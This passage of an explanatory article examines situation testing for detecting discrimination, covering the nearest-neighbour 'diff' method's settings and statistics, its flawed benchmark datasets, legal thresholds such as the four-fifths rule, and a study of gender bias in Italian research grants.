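A flagged woman in this experiment is therefore a borrower who fell behind, and whose nearest neighbours in the protected group fell behind more often than those outside it. This result measures late payments, not refusals, so it doesn't show how the bank treated anybody. It might even be evidence against discrimination against women. A bank that demanded more of women than of men would lend only to the safest women, and we would expect them to repay more reliably than the men. That inference is uncertain too,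 because repayment also depends on what happens to borrowers after they get the loan.

The protected group is also wrong, because the "non-single women" of 2011 include an unknown number of single men. The original documentation, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), lists one code as women who are divorced, separated or married. The repository's corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019), shows that the same code also covers single men, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from the file. Luong and colleagues could hardly have known this from the 1994 documentation, but researchers who used the file after the correction have less of an excuse. Fabris and colleagues consider any experiment that extracts sex from the file noisy at best.

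According to the corrected documentation, the sample also contains far more bad loans than a random selection would. This can widen the differences between groups. Suppose that 10% of the women and 5% of the men in some neighbourhood actually fell behind, and that the sample includes bad loans at five times the rate of good ones. The rates in the sample would then be about 36% and 21%, so a gap of 5 percentage points would become one of about 15, which exceeds the threshold of 0.10.

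Even the patterns need rewording, because the field interpreted as the number of instalments actually gives the size of the instalments relative to the borrower's disposable income. The loan amounts had also been altered by an unknown transformation that preserved their order but not the gaps between them. Patterns about "small loans" still refer to small loans, but the distance function depends on those gaps, so the program may have chosen different neighbours than it would have with the true amounts.

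None of this is a flaw in the algorithm, which an analyst could run on a file of real refusals. But the 65 flagged women are not evidence that this bank discriminated.

### Repairing the records before training a model

Banks and employers also use past decisions to train models that make or recommend new ones. If the past decisions were discriminatory, a model that imitates them well will probably discriminate too. To address this, Luong and colleagues propose flagging people in the training records as before, then changing each flagged refusal to an approval before training the model. The records used to test the model are left unchanged.

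They tested the repair on the Adult dataset, from a US government survey of March 1994. They trained five kinds of classifier to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000, first on the original records and then on the repaired ones. They then counted how many cases the program flagged at t = 0.10 when it used each classifier's predictions as the decisions. For logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, the flagged share fell from 6.61% to 0.61%, while accuracy fell from 85.28% to 84.70%. According to the summary of the results in the MPI-SWS slides, accuracy decreased slightly and the flagged share decreased substantially.

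After the repair, more than nine-tenths of the flagged cases disappeared, and accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points. But the researchers scored the repair by the same criterion they had used to make it. The repair removes flagged refusals from the training data, so a model that learns from the data will tend to produce fewer of them. The result shows that the classifier picked up the change, which it could have failed to do, but it doesn't establish that the model treats people more fairly by any other standard. If the distance function matched the wrong people, the repair would have approved the wrong people, and the flagged share could have fallen just as far.

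The accuracy figures have a different problem because they measure agreement with uncorrected test records. If some refusals in those records were discriminatory, a perfectly fair model would lose accuracy by not reproducing them. MPI-SWS describes the result as a balance between accuracy and fairness, but part of the lost accuracy could come from correcting discriminatory refusals.

#### When the repair goes too far

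The repair can also change too many decisions. In the worked example, the bank refused seven of nine similar women (the complainant and six of her eight neighbours) and three of eight similar men. If these women are similar enough to share the same neighbours, each of the seven refused women has the same diff of 0.375. The program therefore flags all seven and changes their refusals to approvals. The repaired records then show no refusals among the nine women but still show three among the eight men. To treat both groups alike, the program should have left about three of the women's refusals in place.

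A model trained on such records might favour women, depending on the rest of the data and on whether the model can infer a person's sex. The flagged share would not show this, because it counts only members of the protected group whom the model rejects. An analyst could check by running the method again with the groups swapped.

The repair also poses a practical difficulty because it only changes refusals to approvals, which increases the total number of approvals. A lender may be able to make more loans, but a university with a fixed number of places cannot admit everyone marked as approved in the repaired records.

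In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) group the 2011 repair with methods that "massage" the training data by changing recorded outcomes until both groups have the same share of good ones. Their main example is a 2009 method by Kamiran and Calders, which ranks the rejected members of the protected group by how likely they seemed to get a good outcome and changes the outcomes of the highest-ranked.

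The description doesn't really fit the 2011 method, which has no target for the overall shares. The company that was hiring drivers, for example, hired 15 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, and only 5 of the women it refused had a licence. To equalise the shares by changing only women's results, a program would have to turn 45 refusals into job offers, and at least 40 of those women would have no licence. The 2011 method would compare women and men with the same licence status, find similar refusal rates, and change little or nothing.

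#### Incomes are not decisions

Like the German data, the Adult data contain no refusals. They record whether survey respondents, who worked for many different employers, reported earning more or less than $50,000. When women are the protected group, a flagged woman is one who earned less than $50,000 and whose female neighbours did so more often than her male neighbours. This may well reflect discrimination somewhere in the labour market, but there is no single decision-maker for a court to question.

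The result also depends on where the income threshold is set. Fabris and colleagues call the prediction task contrived and note that measured accuracy and fairness are very sensitive to the $50,000 threshold. Suppose similar men in one occupation earn $45,000 and similar women earn $30,000. Everyone earns less than $50,000, so diff is zero. In another occupation, the men earn $51,000 and the women $49,000, and diff reaches its maximum of 1. The method's version for amounts would avoid this problem, but it needs actual incomes, and Adult records only whether each person earned more than $50,000.

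Researchers have used Adult more than any other dataset in this field. Fabris and colleagues found it in 118 of the articles they surveyed, and German Credit in 35. They advise scepticism towards broad real-world claims based on either dataset. The two experiments on the 2011 method show that it runs on ordinary data, produces readable patterns, and changes what a classifier learns. They cannot show how often it flags the right people, because neither dataset records who suffered discrimination.

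### Taking neighbours from any group

Zemel and colleagues introduced the consistency measure, which takes a person's k nearest neighbours from any group. With outcomes written as y = 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and N people in the data, the score is

consistency = 1 − (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − average outcome of the k nearest neighbours of person i|.

A score of 1 means that everyone had the same outcome as their neighbours. The formula printed in 2013 has a sum where it should have an average. With five neighbours, the printed formula would give a lender that approved everybody a score of 0.2 instead of 1. AIF360, a software toolkit for measuring fairness, uses the average, with five neighbours by default.

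In the worked example, the complainant's eight nearest neighbours of either sex are five women and three men. The bank refused four of the women and approved the fifth woman and all three men. Half of the eight got loans, so the complainant contributes a gap of 0.5 to the score. The contribution would be the same if the bank had refused all three men and one woman, because only the total number of refusals matters.

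This makes the score hard to interpret as a measure of discrimination. Here is how it compares with diff for three invented lenders, each with equal numbers of male and female applicants:

| Lender | Consistency | diff for a refused woman |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men have similar records; the lender refuses all women and approves all men | About 0.5 | 1 |
| Women and men have similar records; the lender tosses a coin for each applicant | About 0.5 | About 0 on average |
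| Women and men have very different records; the lender refuses all women and approves all men | 1 | 1 |

The consistency score cannot distinguish the lender who excludes women from the one who tosses a coin. It also gives the third lender a perfect score, as in Žliobaitė's example of segregated neighbourhoods. Žliobaitė advises caution in using the score wherever group membership is closely tied to the attributes used for matching.

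Diff reaches 1 for the third lender only because the program always returns k men, however little they resemble the complainant.

The consistency score reflects arbitrary treatment, such as the coin-tossing lender's, which diff leaves out, and it is still used for that broader purpose. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses it because it is simple, but repeats two warnings from Waller and colleagues (2025), that averaging over everyone can hide unfairness to particular people and that the result is sensitive to the distance function. For example, averaging gives a score of 0.99 to a lender that treats 990 applicants exactly like their neighbours and ten completely unlike theirs.

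Waller and colleagues respond by reporting the gap for each person separately. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) also gives closer neighbours more weight, whereas the 2011 method counts all k equally. Reporting by person brings the measure closer to situation testing, since individuals can see their own results. However, the measure still combines neighbours from both groups, so a woman with a large gap learns that the lender treated her differently from similar applicants, but not whether it treated similar men better.

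## Choosing the number of neighbours, the distance limit and the threshold

Whether the program flags the refused woman in the worked example depends on numbers that somebody has to choose. The 2011 method requires a number of neighbours, k, and a threshold, t. An analyst can add a maximum distance, beyond which nobody counts as a neighbour, and a confidence level, which determines how large a gap must be before the analyst stops attributing it to chance. According to *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, such choices depend on the context of the claim. A court may set them, or the analyst may calculate what a reliable comparison requires.

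### Few neighbours or many

The bank refused six of the eight most similar women and three of the eight most similar men. The same list of neighbours gives very different answers if the program stops earlier:

| k | Women refused | Men refused | diff | Distance of the furthest man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
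| 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.34 |

If t is 0.40, the program flags her at every k up to 7 but not at 8. With k = 1, the result depends on one woman and one man, as in a single pair of visits by testers, except that nobody has prepared these two to be alike. Either decision may have been due to chance. A larger k reduces the effect of chance, but each person it adds resembles the complainant less.

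The bank with two branches shows what happens when k is too large. The manager at North refused 60% of women and 40% of men, while the bank as a whole refused 36% of each. Suppose the branch is the only attribute in the records, and a woman refused at North complains. With k = 39, the program compares her with all the other women at North and with men from the same branch, and diff is about 0.19. With k = 80, there are not enough women at North, so the program adds 41 from South, where refusals are rare, and diff is about zero. If k were large enough to include everybody, diff would be the difference between the two groups' overall refusal rates, which hides the gap between women and men at North.

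Ties are also a problem at this bank. All 80 men at North are at distance zero from the complainant, so with k = 8 the program has to pick eight of them. If it takes the first eight in the file, diff depends on the order of the file. The analyst can avoid this by including everyone who ties for the last place, or by drawing the eight at random many times and averaging the results.

In ordinary k-nearest-neighbour classification, analysts often try several values of k and keep the one that predicts known outcomes best. That doesn't work here, because the outcome of interest is whether someone suffered discrimination, and the records don't contain it.

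### What a threshold means in people

Both shares in diff are counts divided by k, so diff can change only in steps of 1/k. With k = 16, the smallest positive value is 1/16, or 0.0625. A threshold of 0.05 therefore flags every rejected woman whose female neighbours had at least one more refusal than her male neighbours. The number of extra refusals needed to reach the threshold is k × t, rounded up. With k = 8, thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10 have the same effect.

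A threshold this low flags many people by chance. If a lender ignored sex and decided each application by tossing a fair coin, then with k = 16 a rejected woman's female neighbours would have more refusals than her male neighbours 43% of the time and equally many 14% of the time. At t = 0.05, the program would so flag about 43% of the women this lender rejected. With k = 32 and t = 0.10, the settings that Luong and colleagues used on the German credit file, it would still flag about 19%.

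A threshold can also be too high to flag anyone when refusals are rare. If a lender refuses only 4% of applicants, 100 female and 100 male neighbours will include about eight who were refused. Even if all eight are women, diff is only 0.08, below a threshold of 0.10. Žliobaitė recommends dividing the gap by the largest gap possible at the overall rate of good outcomes, which would give a normalised difference of 1 here, the maximum. This makes lenders with different refusal rates easier to compare, but it also gives a few refusals a lot of weight.

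### How much of the gap could be chance

The usual way to allow for chance is to put a confidence interval around diff. Luong and colleagues used a Wald interval, which treats the errors in diff as following a bell curve. If p₁ and p₂ are now the shares of protected and unprotected neighbours whom the bank refused, the interval runs from diff − w to diff + w, where

w = z × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / k]

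and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. In the worked example, p₁ is 0.75 and p₂ is 0.375, so the sum in the numerator is 0.1875 + 0.2344 = 0.4219. Dividing by 8, taking the root and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 0.45. The interval runs from −0.08 to 0.83. It includes zero, so the gap is not statistically significant.

Suppose instead that the program had found 32 neighbours on each side, and that the bank had refused 24 of the women and 12 of the men. The shares and diff are the same as before, but the margin falls to about 0.22, because quadrupling the number of neighbours halves it. The lower end of the interval is then 0.15. An analyst can compare this corrected diff with t, so that the program flags someone only if the gap probably exceeds t. The program would then flag her at t = 0.10 but not at t = 0.20, although the uncorrected diff is 0.375.

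*Counterfactual Situation Testing* instead uses a one-sided interval, because the complaint is only that the protected group fared worse. For 95% confidence, z is then 1.645. With eight neighbours on each side, the margin is 0.378, still just above the diff of 0.375. This later method also sets the tolerated gap at zero by default and uses the interval to judge whether a positive diff is convincing.

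The meaning of "chance" is not obvious here, because the neighbours are the nearest people in the file, not a random sample. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* compares the procedure to tossing a coin repeatedly to find out whether it is fair. A bank will not consider the same woman's application 32 times, so its decisions on 32 similar women stand in for the repetitions. This is reasonable if the neighbours are interchangeable. If they are not, the confidence interval still accounts only for chance, so a poor match can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

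#### When the interval has no width

The Wald formula fails when each share is either 0 or 1, because p(1 − p) is then zero for both groups. With k = 1, the bank refused the nearest woman and approved the nearest man, so diff is 1 with a margin of zero. Taken literally, this result would prove discrimination from only two decisions. If the bank approved all sixteen neighbours, the formula would give a gap of zero, again with no margin, which would wrongly rule out discrimination.

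For small samples, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* refers readers to the statistician Robert Newcombe's 1998 work on alternative intervals, including exact ones. The interval now named after him combines separate intervals for the two shares, which stay wide even when a share is 0 or 1. It gives much more believable ranges, from −0.12 to 1 for the single pair and from −0.32 to 0.32 for the sixteen approvals.

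Exact methods count the possible arrangements instead of relying on a bell curve. In the worked example, the bank refused nine of the sixteen neighbours. Fisher's exact test calculates how often six or more of those nine refusals would fall on the eight women if the refusals were distributed at random. This happens in 1,800 of the 11,440 possible arrangements, or about 16%.

#### How many neighbours a test needs

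An analyst can also use a power analysis to choose k, based on the gap in refusal rates that the test should be able to detect. Suppose a bank refuses 50% of women like the complainant and 30% of similar men. To have an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the analyst needs about 72 neighbours on each side. For refusal rates of 40% and 30%, the analyst needs about 280. Few applicants have 280 close counterparts of each sex, so the k needed for adequate power will often be far larger than the number of sufficiently similar applicants.

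A result that isn't significant at k = 8 is therefore weak evidence that the bank treated the sexes alike. Žliobaitė warns against inferring equal treatment from a non-significant result, and adds that a significant difference may still be trivial. A complainant may not need a significant result anyway, because courts do not apply a fixed statistical standard to a prima facie case.

### Testing thousands of people

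An analyst with a file of thousands of decisions will probably run the program for everyone in it. Suppose a bank has refused 4,000 women but treats the sexes identically, and the analyst tests each woman at the 5% level. About 200 will have a significant gap by chance. If the program flags 260 of 4,000 women at a real bank, most of the flags may be false alarms, and the analyst can't tell from a woman's result whether hers is one of them.

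The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 4,000 tests, a woman's gap counts as significant only if chance would produce one that large no more than about once in 80,000 cases. If k is 32 and the bank refused about half the neighbours, the diff must be at least roughly 0.47, or 15 more refusals among the women than among the men. If a bank really did refuse 60% of women and 40% of similar men, the test would detect only one or two in a hundred of the women affected.

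Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure is less strict than corrections that try to prevent even one false alarm. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the people flagged. This suits an equality body deciding which files to open, because it can accept that one in ten will be false alarms. The procedure is less suitable for accusing a bank of discriminating against a named person.

#### Shared neighbours

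The tests are also not independent. Two women with nearly identical records have nearly the same neighbours, so if a few unlucky refusals push one of them over the threshold, they will probably push the other over too. In an extreme case, the 4,000 women fall into 100 clusters of 40, and everyone in a cluster has practically the same neighbours. The expected number of false alarms is still 200, but they come in groups of 40, and the standard deviation of the count is about 87, compared with 14 for independent tests. A total of 260, which would be very surprising if the tests were independent, would then be quite ordinary.

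With k = 32, the results for 40 flagged women with similar records may all depend on the same 64 decisions, so they are not 40 separate pieces of evidence.

Simulation can deal with both problems. The analyst estimates each applicant's chance of refusal from the admissible attributes alone, uses those chances to generate a new set of decisions for the whole file, and runs the program again. Repeating this a thousand times shows how many flags to expect from a bank that ignores sex, while keeping all the shared neighbours in place. The result depends on how accurate the estimated chances are, but the bank and the complainant can both check how the analyst arrived at them.

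A woman who complained before anyone calculated her diff is in a better position, because her case involves only one test. She loses this advantage if her lawyer tries k = 4, 8, 16 and 32 and reports whichever gives the widest gap.

### When nobody is similar enough

The program always finds k neighbours, even if they barely resemble the complainant. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* mentions an optional maximum distance, ε. With this limit, the program keeps only those of the k nearest neighbours who are within ε of the complainant.

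With ε = 0.25, the worked example keeps seven women and five men, and the bank refused six of the women and two of the men. Diff rises from 0.375 to 6/7 − 2/5 = 0.46. Since the two sides now differ in size, the margin formula must divide each side's term by its own number of neighbours. The one-sided Wald interval now just excludes zero, but Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable with so few people, still gives a probability of 15%, almost the same as before.

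To interpret a distance limit of 0.25, one has to translate it into differences between people. With four attributes, the limit allows a complete mismatch on one, so Man C, who wanted furniture rather than a car, still counts. It allows five complete mismatches if there are twenty attributes.

The program can't test people who have no neighbours within the limit, or too few for a comparison. Suppose a bank refused 400 women, and the program finds enough neighbours for 300 of them and flags 60. The flagged share is 20% of the women it could test. Reporting it as 15% of all rejected women would wrongly treat the 100 untested women as cleared. The untested women will tend to be those with unusual careers or finances, whom a loan officer may also find hard to assess. EU law lets them argue about how the bank would have treated a comparable man, but the program can't make that comparison because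 the records contain no such man.

#### Too many attributes

Close matches become scarce as attributes are added, even though adding them seems to make the comparison fairer. Among 1,000 male applicants described by five independent, evenly split yes-or-no attributes, about 31 will match the complainant exactly. With twenty such attributes, each man has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching her exactly. The nearest man will differ from her on about three attributes, and the 32nd nearest on six. Real attributes are correlated, so the effect is weaker in real data, but an analyst who includes every available column will still end up comparing people who are not very alike.

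#### Small minorities

A small protected group causes a subtler error, because the two sets of neighbours may not be equally close. Suppose a lender refuses 60% of applicants who earn less than €3,000 a month and 20% of those who earn more, whatever their ethnic origin. A rejected minority applicant earns €3,200. The majority is large, so the 32 nearest majority applicants all earn over €3,000, and the lender refused about 20% of them. The minority is small and mostly poorer, so only 12 of the 32 nearest minority applicants earn over €3,000, and the lender refused about 45% of these 32.

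Diff is therefore about 0.25, although the lender ignored ethnic origin. This gap exceeds the Wald margin of 0.22, so it counts as significant. A larger k would not help, because it would bring in still more people with low incomes. Better safeguards are a maximum distance and a simple check that the two sets of neighbours have similar average incomes. If the averages are not similar, the two sets are not comparable, whatever the confidence interval is.

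### Thresholds borrowed from the law

Luong and colleagues cited a 5% difference from British law and the four-fifths rule from the United States as guides for choosing t. Neither transfers well to diff.

The British source is the *Sex Discrimination Act 1975*, which gives no such figure in its original definition of indirect discrimination or in the later versions described here. Under the original definition, an employer discriminated indirectly if the proportion of women who could comply with a requirement was "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men, and the employer could not justify the requirement. A later version, reproduced in Brightmine's employment-law guide *Sex discrimination*, referred to a "considerably larger proportion" of women suffering a detriment. In October 2005, ministers replaced that wording with one about particular disadvantage.

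The 5% figure may come from a court case. XpertHR's *Sex discrimination* reports that in 1998 the Court of Appeal ruled on the case of a train driver who could not work London Underground's new roster. All the men in the comparison could work it, as could 95% of the women. The court held that 95% could still count as considerably smaller than 100%, but it did not set five percentage points as a minimum difference.

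At least one tribunal has accepted a smaller gap. In *Chief Constable of Avon & Somerset Constabulary v. Chew* (2001), an Employment Appeal Tribunal case, the force of a police officer and single mother required part-time officers to follow its shift pattern. The original tribunal found that 10 of 435 women could not comply, compared with 1 of 2,581 men, so 97.70% of women and 99.96% of men could. It held this gap of 2.26 points sufficient, reasoning that the difference was statistically significant, that at least ten women were unable to comply, and that childcare explained the pattern. The Chief Constable appealed, mainly on the ground that the percentage gap was too small.

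The figures in *Chew* also show how much the result depends on the choice of measure. Women were about 59 times as likely as men to be unable to comply, but this ratio is unreliable because only one man was unable to comply. The Act did not specify whether to subtract the proportions or divide them, though Luong and colleagues read it as setting a difference and Žliobaitė read it as setting a ratio.

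A more basic objection is that "considerably smaller" was part of the definition of indirect discrimination, while situation testing mainly detects direct discrimination. For direct discrimination, the Act required only that the employer treated a woman less favourably because of her sex, with no minimum gap. A tolerated gap of zero, with an interval to allow for chance, therefore seems closer to the law than any fixed percentage.

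#### The four-fifths rule

Under the American Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies will generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Smaller differences can also count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

The rule compares selection rates, and diff uses refusal rates. Anyone who applies four-fifths, or its inverse of 1.25, to refusals will get wrong answers in both directions:

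| Refusal rates, protected and unprotected | Ratio of refusals | diff | Selection rates | Ratio of selections | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 2 | 0.05 | 90% and 95% | 0.95 | Passes |
| 90% and 80% | 1.125 | 0.10 | 10% and 20% | 0.50 | Fails |

No single value of t can reproduce the rule either. A selection rate is below four-fifths of the other when 1 − p₁ < 0.8(1 − p₂), which rearranges to

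p₁ − p₂ > 0.2 × (1 − p₂).

The equivalent threshold for diff is 0.19 if the lender refuses 5% of the unprotected neighbours, and 0.04 if it refuses 80% of them. Žliobaitė found the same instability in simulations where the true level of discrimination was known. When few people got the good outcome, ratio measures could indicate severe discrimination where there was almost none, and Žliobaitė advises against using them.

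In *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, Raghavan and Kim (2026) argue that significance tests such as Fisher's correct some of the rule's faults but share others. They also distinguish courts, which use such tests to review a past practice, from developers, who use them as targets when building a model. This distinction also matters for t. If a lender adjusts its model until nobody's diff reaches 0.10, a later audit at 0.10 will find no discrimination, even if many women have a diff of 0.09.

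The future of the four-fifths rule is in doubt. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the order aims to end liability for disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, in every field as far as possible. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which called the 1978 guidelines that contain the rule unconstitutional but acknowledged that they were "still in effect today".

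According to Crowell & Moring, the opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face liability for disparate impact under Title VII, the federal statute on job discrimination. But agencies have begun to act on it. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its part of them. The National Law Review describes an official timetable that projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

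Analysts can still compare similar people. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can support an inference of intentional discrimination, and a large diff among close matches is evidence of that kind. But American analysts now have even less reason to derive t from the four-fifths rule.

### Reporting the settings

Since no law supplies the settings, an analyst has to justify them and show how much the result depends on them. For the worked example, a defensible report would include the following:

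- When the analyst chose k, t, ε and the confidence level, and whether this was before anyone had seen the complainant's diff.
- The result for other values of k. Here diff falls from 1 at k = 1 to 0.375 at k = 8.
- How close the neighbours are. The furthest woman is at 0.27 and the furthest man at 0.34, which calls for a comparison of the two sets attribute by attribute. The report should also explain how the program broke ties.
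- The reason for t, and what it means in people. With k = 8, a threshold of 0.10 takes one extra refusal, and one of 0.40 takes four.
- The type of interval, and whether it is one-sided. The two-sided Wald interval runs from −0.08 to 0.83, and Fisher's test gives 16%.
- How many other people the analyst tested, how many had too few neighbours to test, and how many flags a lender that ignored sex would have produced.

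## Looking for gender discrimination in Italian research grants

The German credit file and the Adult survey contain no refusals, so they could not show how the 2011 method performs on real decisions. *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation* (Romei, Ruggieri and Turini, 2013) applied the method to 3,790 applications for Italian research grants, about 95% of which failed at the first stage.

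### The call and its reviewers

In December 2008, Italy's ministry for universities and research, MIUR, invited young scientists in every field to apply to a scheme called "Future in Research". Programme 1 was for researchers under 33 without a permanent post, and Programme 2 was for those under 39 with one. According to MIUR's notice to applicants, *Programma “Futuro in Ricerca”*, they requested about €2.9 billion in total, and the ministry had €50 million.

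In the first stage, each proposal could receive up to 8 points for scientific relevance, 7 for impact, 15 for scientific and technical value, and 10 for the quality of the partnership. Only proposals with the full 40 points went on to the second stage, an interview with a panel of experts. In *La ricerca nella nebbia*, an article critical of the scheme, Maurino (2010) reports that a single reviewer assessed each proposal and that many proposals failed with 39 points.

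Only the reviewers seem to have been anonymous in this review, which Romei and colleagues call blind. The application form, MIUR's *Progetto di Ricerca* (2009), asked for the project leader's name, CV and main publications, so a reviewer could usually tell the leader's gender.

| | Women applying | Women passing review | Men applying | Men passing review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 923 | 31 (3.4%) | 881 | 43 (4.9%) |
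| Programme 2 | 792 | 31 (3.9%) | 1,194 | 100 (8.4%) |

The gap in refusal rates was only 1.5 percentage points in Programme 1 and 4.5 in Programme 2. But women's chance of passing was 69% of men's in Programme 1 and 47% in Programme 2.

Romei and colleagues treated women who led proposals as the protected group and tested for discrimination in the first-stage review. They left out the interviews, partly because only 205 applicants got that far. The interview panels had also met the applicants in person, and nobody had recorded how well the applicants spoke or answered questions.

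### Which proposals counted as similar

The ministry supplied anonymised records. For matching, the researchers used every attribute they had prepared except the leader's gender and the results of the evaluation. Within each programme this left 26 attributes:

- Eight described the people: the leader's age, title, region, city and type of institution, number of publications, average number of authors per publication, and the number of women among the project's investigators.
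- Nine described the budget, including the total cost, the grant requested, and the number and cost of young researchers and of internationally known researchers to be hired.
- Nine described the research area, using up to three fields at three levels of detail.

They chose these attributes because they considered them a fair approximation of what the reviewers had seen, which was the proposal, the leader's CV and publications, and the budget. But the budget probably has too much influence. Nine of the thirteen numerical attributes are budget figures, several of them overlapping, and only one is the number of publications. The matching also did not use the proposals' abstracts and keywords, which were in the database.

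The number of women investigators is a questionable attribute to match on because it appears to include the leader. A woman running a project alone would score 1, and a man doing the same would score 0. The men who match her exactly on this attribute have a woman in charge of another research unit, so the program would tend to compare her with men who have larger partnerships. Romei and colleagues later removed the attribute from some of their regressions because it might itself reflect gender discrimination, but they had used it in the matching.

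### How many women the program flagged

After trying k = 4, 8, 16 and 32, the researchers chose k = 8, so the program compared each rejected woman's proposal with sixteen others. They set t at 0.10, which they describe as stricter than the 5% used in some legal systems, although the two thresholds have the same effect when k is 8.

The program flagged 26% of the 892 women rejected in Programme 1 and 38% of the 761 rejected in Programme 2, or roughly 230 and 290 women. Many of these flags could be due to chance. So few proposals passed that most sets of eight neighbours contain no successful proposal, and a single successful man is then enough to flag a woman. If every proposal in Programme 1 had had the same 4.1% chance of passing, regardless of who led it, the program would still have flagged about 21% of the rejected women. In Programme 2, where 6.6% passed, it would have flagged about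 28%.

The excess over chance is therefore about 5 percentage points in Programme 1 and 10 in Programme 2. The first could easily be a coincidence, because many of the women must have shared neighbours. The second is more persuasive, but nobody can tell which of the 290 women account for the excess.

The researchers also ran the program on each of the four scores in Programme 2, treating anything below full marks as a refusal. The gaps were widest for impact. This is a little surprising, because impact is a judgement about the proposal, and *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 article, reports that women generally succeed about as often as men unless the review focuses on the researcher rather than the proposal.

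### Where the flags clustered

Romei and colleagues trained decision trees and rule-finding programs to describe the flagged women, as in the 2011 experiments. The most accurate tree for Programme 1 had 2,051 end points, more than twice the number of proposals it described and too many for a lawyer to check. They therefore picked four rules from the ten best classifiers, based on numerical performance, readability and relation to known stereotypes.

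They then checked each rule with logistic regression. This estimates how a leader's gender affects the odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) when the other recorded attributes stay the same. For Programme 1 as a whole, women's odds were 0.72 times men's, which was not statistically significant. For Programme 2 they were 0.42 times men's, significant at the 99% level. Here are the results within the four clusters:

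| Cluster | Women who passed | Men who passed | Women's odds relative to men's | Reported significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1, life sciences: at least two young researchers costing €244,000 or more; leader has at most 12 publications, averaging 8.4 authors or more | 0 of 25 | 2 of 8 | 0.19 | 90% |
| Programme 2, physical and analytical chemistry: total cost of €1,358,000 or more; leader aged 35 or under | 0 of 11 | 2 of 9 | 0.25 | 95% |
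| Programme 1: young researchers costing €187,000 or more and internationally known ones costing €70,000 or more | 0 of 14 | 4 of 16 | 0.42 | Not significant |
| Programme 2: leader aged 32 or under; grant request of €310,000 or more | 1 of 70 | 16 of 131 | 0.30 | 99% |

The two methods agree on three clusters but disagree on the one listed third in the table, the proposals with expensive staff. The program had flagged 12 of the 14 women in that cluster, but the regression could not rule out chance. On closer inspection, the researchers found that women had budgeted proportionately more for internationally known researchers, while the call was meant to create jobs for young ones. Reviewers may have marked the proposals down for that reason. Because the call set no limit on such spending, Romei and colleagues leave open, as a matter for legal argument, whether this would justify the refusals.

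For the life sciences cluster, they suggest statistical discrimination, meaning that reviewers used gender as a substitute for information they lacked. These leaders had few publications and many co-authors, so their own contributions were hard to judge. This is plausible, but the records don't show what the reviewers were thinking.

#### How much the regression adds

The regression is a weaker check than it seems, because it used the same records that produced the rules. The program searched for clusters where women did worse than similar men, and the regression then confirmed the difference in those clusters. Any large dataset will contain some such clusters, and the reported significance levels are not adjusted for the search.

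The clusters are also tiny. In the life sciences, the regression estimated the effects of more than a dozen variables from 33 proposals, only two of which had passed. In chemistry, the estimated effect of gender is about the same size as its standard error (−1.37 and 1.38 on a logarithmic scale), which would not normally count as significant. The reported significance level may come from a different kind of test, since the researchers used a special form of regression for cases where no woman passed, but the result still depends on two successful men.

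The estimates are too imprecise to support Romei and colleagues' conclusion that women in the two Programme 2 clusters faced more bias than women in the programme generally. The fourth cluster, with 201 proposals, is the most convincing of the four, but its gap may just be the programme-wide gap measured in a large sample.

The four clusters also contain only about 84 of the roughly 520 flagged women. The best evidence in the study is probably the regression for all of Programme 2, which needed neither nearest neighbours nor a search for rules. The program contributed by suggesting where to look, and young women asking for medium or large grants would be a sensible group to investigate first.

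### A general process

The researchers turned their work on the grants into a general procedure, which Ruggieri and Turini, in *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery*, summarised in 2016. ("KDD" stands for knowledge discovery in databases.) It has four steps:

1. Prepare a table with one row per person, containing the protected characteristic, the decision and the admissible attributes. If the records omit something like ethnic origin, the analyst may have to survey the people concerned.
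2. Calculate diff for each member of the protected group, using several values of k. The analyst can repeat this for other groups or combinations of groups. In the grants study, women from southern Italian institutions had no larger gaps than women in general.
3. Choose t and describe the flagged people with a readable classifier, giving up some accuracy for simplicity.
4. Rank the resulting rules, test the best ones with regression, and give them to a legal expert, who may send the analyst back to an earlier step.

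Ruggieri and Turini argue that lawyers and regulators will accept such methods only as part of a structured process that complies with the law. That seems right. The last step is especially useful, because people found the budget explanation for the third cluster only by looking at the proposals behind the rule. But going back to change k, t or the classifier also gives the analyst more chances to find something by accident, and the process has no step for testing the rules on records that weren't used to find them. Holding back half of the Italian applications would have left very few successes in each half, so a later round of the same scheme would have been a better test.

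### Scores that could carry the bias

Romei and colleagues were right not to match proposals on the reviewers' scores. The scores may seem the best available measure of a proposal's quality, but matching on them can hide bias in the scoring. Suppose a reviewer gave 40 points to good proposals from men and 39 to equally good ones from women. If the program matched on the total score, it would compare each rejected woman with other people who had 39, all of whom had also been rejected. Diff would be zero for every woman, however biased the reviewer was.

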